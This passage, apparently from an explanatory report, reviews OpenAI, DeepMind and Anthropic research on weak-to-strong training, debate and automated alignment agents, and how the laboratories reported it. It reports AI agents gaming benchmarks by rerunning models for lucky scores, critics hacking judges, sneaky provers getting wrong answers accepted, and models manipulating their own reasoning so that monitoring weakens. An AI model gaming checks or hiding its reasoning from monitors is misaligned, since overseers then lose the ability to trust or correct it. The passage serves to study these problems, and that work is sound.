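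The production test also provides little evidence about the method behind Anthropic's headline score of 0.97. Anthropic's news post describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the technical post identifies it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, Anthropic has not published a production test of the 0.97 method.

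### Work since April 2026

In May 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute discussed the study as an example of what AI agents can already do in safety research, which is to improve a measure that people have chosen. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that people must still do the harder part, judging whether the result will hold outside the experiment or whether the agents have merely learned to raise the score. They expect this to get more difficult because, if developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

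Anthropic's own follow-up in August 2026 corrected several weaknesses of the April experiment but studied a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. A separate model read the agents' code before each run and rejected methods that broke the rules.

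For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalize. This is relevant to the April study, where the agents spent all their time on a single chat task.

Gaming became less of a problem but did not disappear. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 was the method they reported for any behaviour.

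The follow-up also came closer to having a weaker model train a stronger one at full scale. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

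This result is better than that of the Sonnet 4 test, but it doesn't show that weak labels can train a strong model. Sonnet 5 received a score from automated safety audits after each attempt, so it didn't have to identify the right behaviour itself. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its results to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

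Other recent work uses "weak-to-strong" in yet another sense. In *Allspark*, for instance, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to contribute steps to a larger model's reasoning, but they reward the small model using known correct answers. This may make large models cheaper to improve, but it leaves out the flawed supervision that OpenAI's experiment was designed to study.

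## How did the laboratories report these results, and what did they do next?

All three laboratories disclosed disappointing results, but OpenAI and Anthropic left the results that mattered most in practice out of their opening summaries. DeepMind's 2024 abstract was closer to its full findings, and some of the same researchers later trained models with debate. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its weak-to-strong paper five months after publishing it, and two of the paper's authors later worked on the same problem at Anthropic.

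### Abstracts and announcements

In the abstract of OpenAI's paper, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4, trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, but that ordinary training on weak labels left stronger models far short of their full ability. They list reward modelling among the tasks but don't mention until the introduction that its results, on ChatGPT preference data, were "particularly poor". There they also say that none of their methods works consistently in all settings.

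In the introduction, they also call their results "highly encouraging", while describing the methods as proofs of concept that they don't recommend deploying. They are more pessimistic about RLHF there than in the abstract. They write in the abstract that such techniques "may scale poorly" to superhuman models, and in the introduction that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" without more work.

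A chart near the start of Burns and colleagues' paper makes the progress look more general than it was. It shows improvements on all three kinds of task, but each improvement came from a different method. The student in the reward-modelling panel is a GPT-3.5-level model, while the student in the other two is GPT-4. Burns and colleagues state both facts in the caption.

In the announcement, Burns and colleagues first say that a GPT-2-level model can draw out "most of GPT‑4's capabilities", and only later limit this claim to language tasks. They say plainly that their main method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They also list stopping training at the best possible point as a promising approach, without mentioning that finding that point requires the correct answers.

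DeepMind's 2024 abstract calls the results "mixed" on tasks where the judge and debaters have the same information. In the body, Kenton and colleagues write that "we see neither" of the two outcomes that would have been strong evidence for debate: clearly beating the unaided judge, and matching a judge that had read the article. This slightly understates the results on the extractive tasks, where three of the four judges did better with debate than without help. The abstract also mentions that judges accepted fewer wrong answers in open debate but not that they rejected more right ones, which makes the open debate results look better than they were. Kenton and colleagues call the evidence "weakly promising" and remain optimistic, partly because they had not yet trained the debaters or judges.

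In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues call the training results a positive update and include the main caveat, that an unrestricted critic tends to hack the judge. They also write there that debate maintained the judge's performance "throughout training", but in the body they say that it stayed stable for much longer than without a critic, and they compare how quickly it declined in different versions of debate.

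Anthropic's news post begins its results with the score of 0.97 and reports the failed production test on Claude Sonnet 4 after the successful tests on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues use the same order in the technical post and leave the production test out of the opening summary. Both posts suggest that the trial was too limited to rule the method out. Anthropic also offers a less hopeful explanation, that the agents "tend to capitalize on opportunities unique to the models and datasets" they receive. If that is why the method failed, a better way of asking Sonnet 4 for its judgements might not make the method work.

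### Modest claims, difficult settings

One reasonable view is that these were first tests, that their low scores are a starting point for later work, and that the researchers never claimed to have solved the problem. Burns and colleagues end their abstract by saying that empirical progress on supervising superhuman models is feasible. They also say that benchmark scores alone could never justify enough trust in a method for such models. DeepMind's 2024 study was a trial run before debate training.

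A less favourable view is that the methods did worst in the tests that were most like real use. These involved reward modelling, which is part of how developers train chatbots; DeepMind's closed tasks, which come closest to having a supervisor who is less capable than the AI, not just less informed; and Sonnet 4, which was a production model.

Both views can be right, since a laboratory can make modest claims about a method that doesn't work. The case for the second view is strongest for OpenAI's preference data, where recovery was low across many pairs of models. It is weaker for DeepMind's closed tasks, because the debaters were untrained. It is weakest for Sonnet 4, where Anthropic tried one method with one simple way of asking the model.

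The first view is somewhat too generous to OpenAI. Burns and colleagues also wrote that very simple methods could "drastically improve" how well weak supervisors draw out a strong model's knowledge. This is a fair description of the language results, but it is much less accurate for the preference data.

### Outside reactions

Julian Michael, who had run debate experiments at New York University, discussed DeepMind's study in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said of tasks with no hidden text that the researchers "didn't get positive results for debate, which is a little bit disappointing".

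Michael did not conclude that debate had failed. The models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and Michael expected competitive results to take as much investment as companies already put into RLHF. Michael also wanted evidence that debate could make the trained model itself more accurate. DeepMind measured this in 2026.

Michael also doubted that a perfect version of debate would solve alignment. A judge might reliably tell whether a model followed an instruction, but the instruction may not express what the user wanted, and users can be wrong about what they want.

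Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* gave a more favorable account of the DeepMind study, reporting that "debate always led to more accuracy" across all tasks and setups. That is roughly true when debate is compared with consultancy, but not when it is compared with direct question answering, since two of the four judges did worse on closed tasks after a debate than alone. The article also quotes Kenton as saying that debate might not beat simple baselines on some tasks.

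Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, told Quanta Magazine that the findings were "steps toward the right direction". He also asked in what way debaters must be better than the judge, because an advantage in knowledge may not work like an advantage in reasoning. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the test questions had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are ambiguous or need nuance. Kenton and colleagues accept this limitation in their 2026 paper, and expect judges to have more trouble telling flattery or plausible arguments from sound reasoning when there is no objective answer.

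### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI presented the weak-to-strong paper as the first from its Superalignment team, which it had formed earlier in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI also released code for the experiments and started a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers.

By May 2024 the team no longer existed as a separate unit. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both co-written the paper, left that week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had not put enough computing power into controlling systems smarter than people. Chief executive Sam Altman agreed that there was much more to do, and president Greg Brockman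 replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that three more authors, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had left by August. At least five of the paper's twelve authors had therefore left within nine months of its publication. Neither news report connects the departures to the results of the weak-to-strong experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some of the remaining safety staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

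OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct sequel to the paper. Its closest later work is probably *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues. In this method, a prover model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a less capable verifier estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. In one role the prover is trained to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the other, called "sneaky", it is trained to get wrong solutions accepted. If training succeeds, the verifier accepts the correct solutions and rejects wrong ones from any sneaky prover of the same kind.

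Training a prover to write solutions that a weak verifier model could check also had a mixed result, because it made the solutions less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the trained prover was right on about 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. It also reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The original method is not weak-to-strong training in the 2023 sense, because rewarding the prover for playing its role requires knowing which solutions are correct.

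More recently, OpenAI has applied oversight to its own programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer for code that AI systems write faster than people can check. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer checked every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. This is scalable oversight in daily use, but it doesn't test whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model, because the reviewer and the code writer are part of the same model. Developers may also react positively to a review that missed a serious bug.

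In the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. The weak-to-strong paper studied one form of that problem, but Pachocki does not mention its method. To check how its models generalize, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring their written reasoning, without training that reasoning to look acceptable. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The essay concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

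### DeepMind and Anthropic continue

Four researchers worked on both DeepMind's 2024 study and its 2026 paper. In the earlier study they had hoped that training would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill, but only the debaters' skill improved.

DeepMind's weak judges once stood in only for people, but they now also represent the AI judges that might be used in real training. In the blog post on the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues say they expect current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol. This makes a weaker AI judge a more realistic test, but the experiments provide less evidence about whether people can follow the arguments themselves.

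The DeepMind team plans to try debate on "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging writing or open-ended research, where no program can check the answer. They suggest measuring success against a more powerful model's verdicts instead of ground truth, so the score would depend on that model being right.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's researchers focused their scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. Leike says they don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, a method that helps a judge reason could show no improvement on those tasks, even if it would help on harder problems.

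Leike and Kirchner also co-wrote Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong study. Anthropic says it chose this problem partly because a general solution could help train the agents to evaluate fuzzier research. Kirchner also worked with Chen and colleagues on the August follow-up. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic plans more work on production-grade models.

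### What outsiders cannot check

| Experiment | Available to outsiders | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Code, language datasets, chess puzzles | ChatGPT preference data, the base models |
| DeepMind, 2024 | Question sets, one open judge model | Weights of the other models |
| DeepMind, 2026 | Access to the judge model | Mathematics problems, training algorithm, starting model |
| Anthropic, 2026, small models | Code, datasets, both models | Little of importance |
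| Anthropic, 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 | Outline of the method | Preference data, training systems, model weights |

For both weak-to-strong studies, outsiders can check the encouraging results more easily than the disappointing ones. EleutherAI repeated the basic language experiment with open models, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test on ChatGPT preferences. Anyone with enough computing power can try the methods that Anthropic's agents found on the small models, but outsiders can't repeat the test on Sonnet 4. They therefore have to rely on the companies' explanations of what went wrong.

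Results that a laboratory never published are even harder to assess. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on the alignment blog it launched in December 2025, says the blog is partly for work "that otherwise wouldn't have been published". In the forum post *Announcing*, an OpenAI researcher recalls finding more safety research inside the company than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. In 2024, Kokotajlo made a more serious allegation, describing a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI withheld a failed oversight experiment.

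Laboratories publish some of their failures. In the 2026 debate paper, Kenton and colleagues describe two other attempts to reduce reward hacking. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made the hacking faster, and requiring numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy. But Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues' AI agents log every failed attempt automatically, and the researchers suggest using such logs as a searchable record so that others don't repeat the failures.
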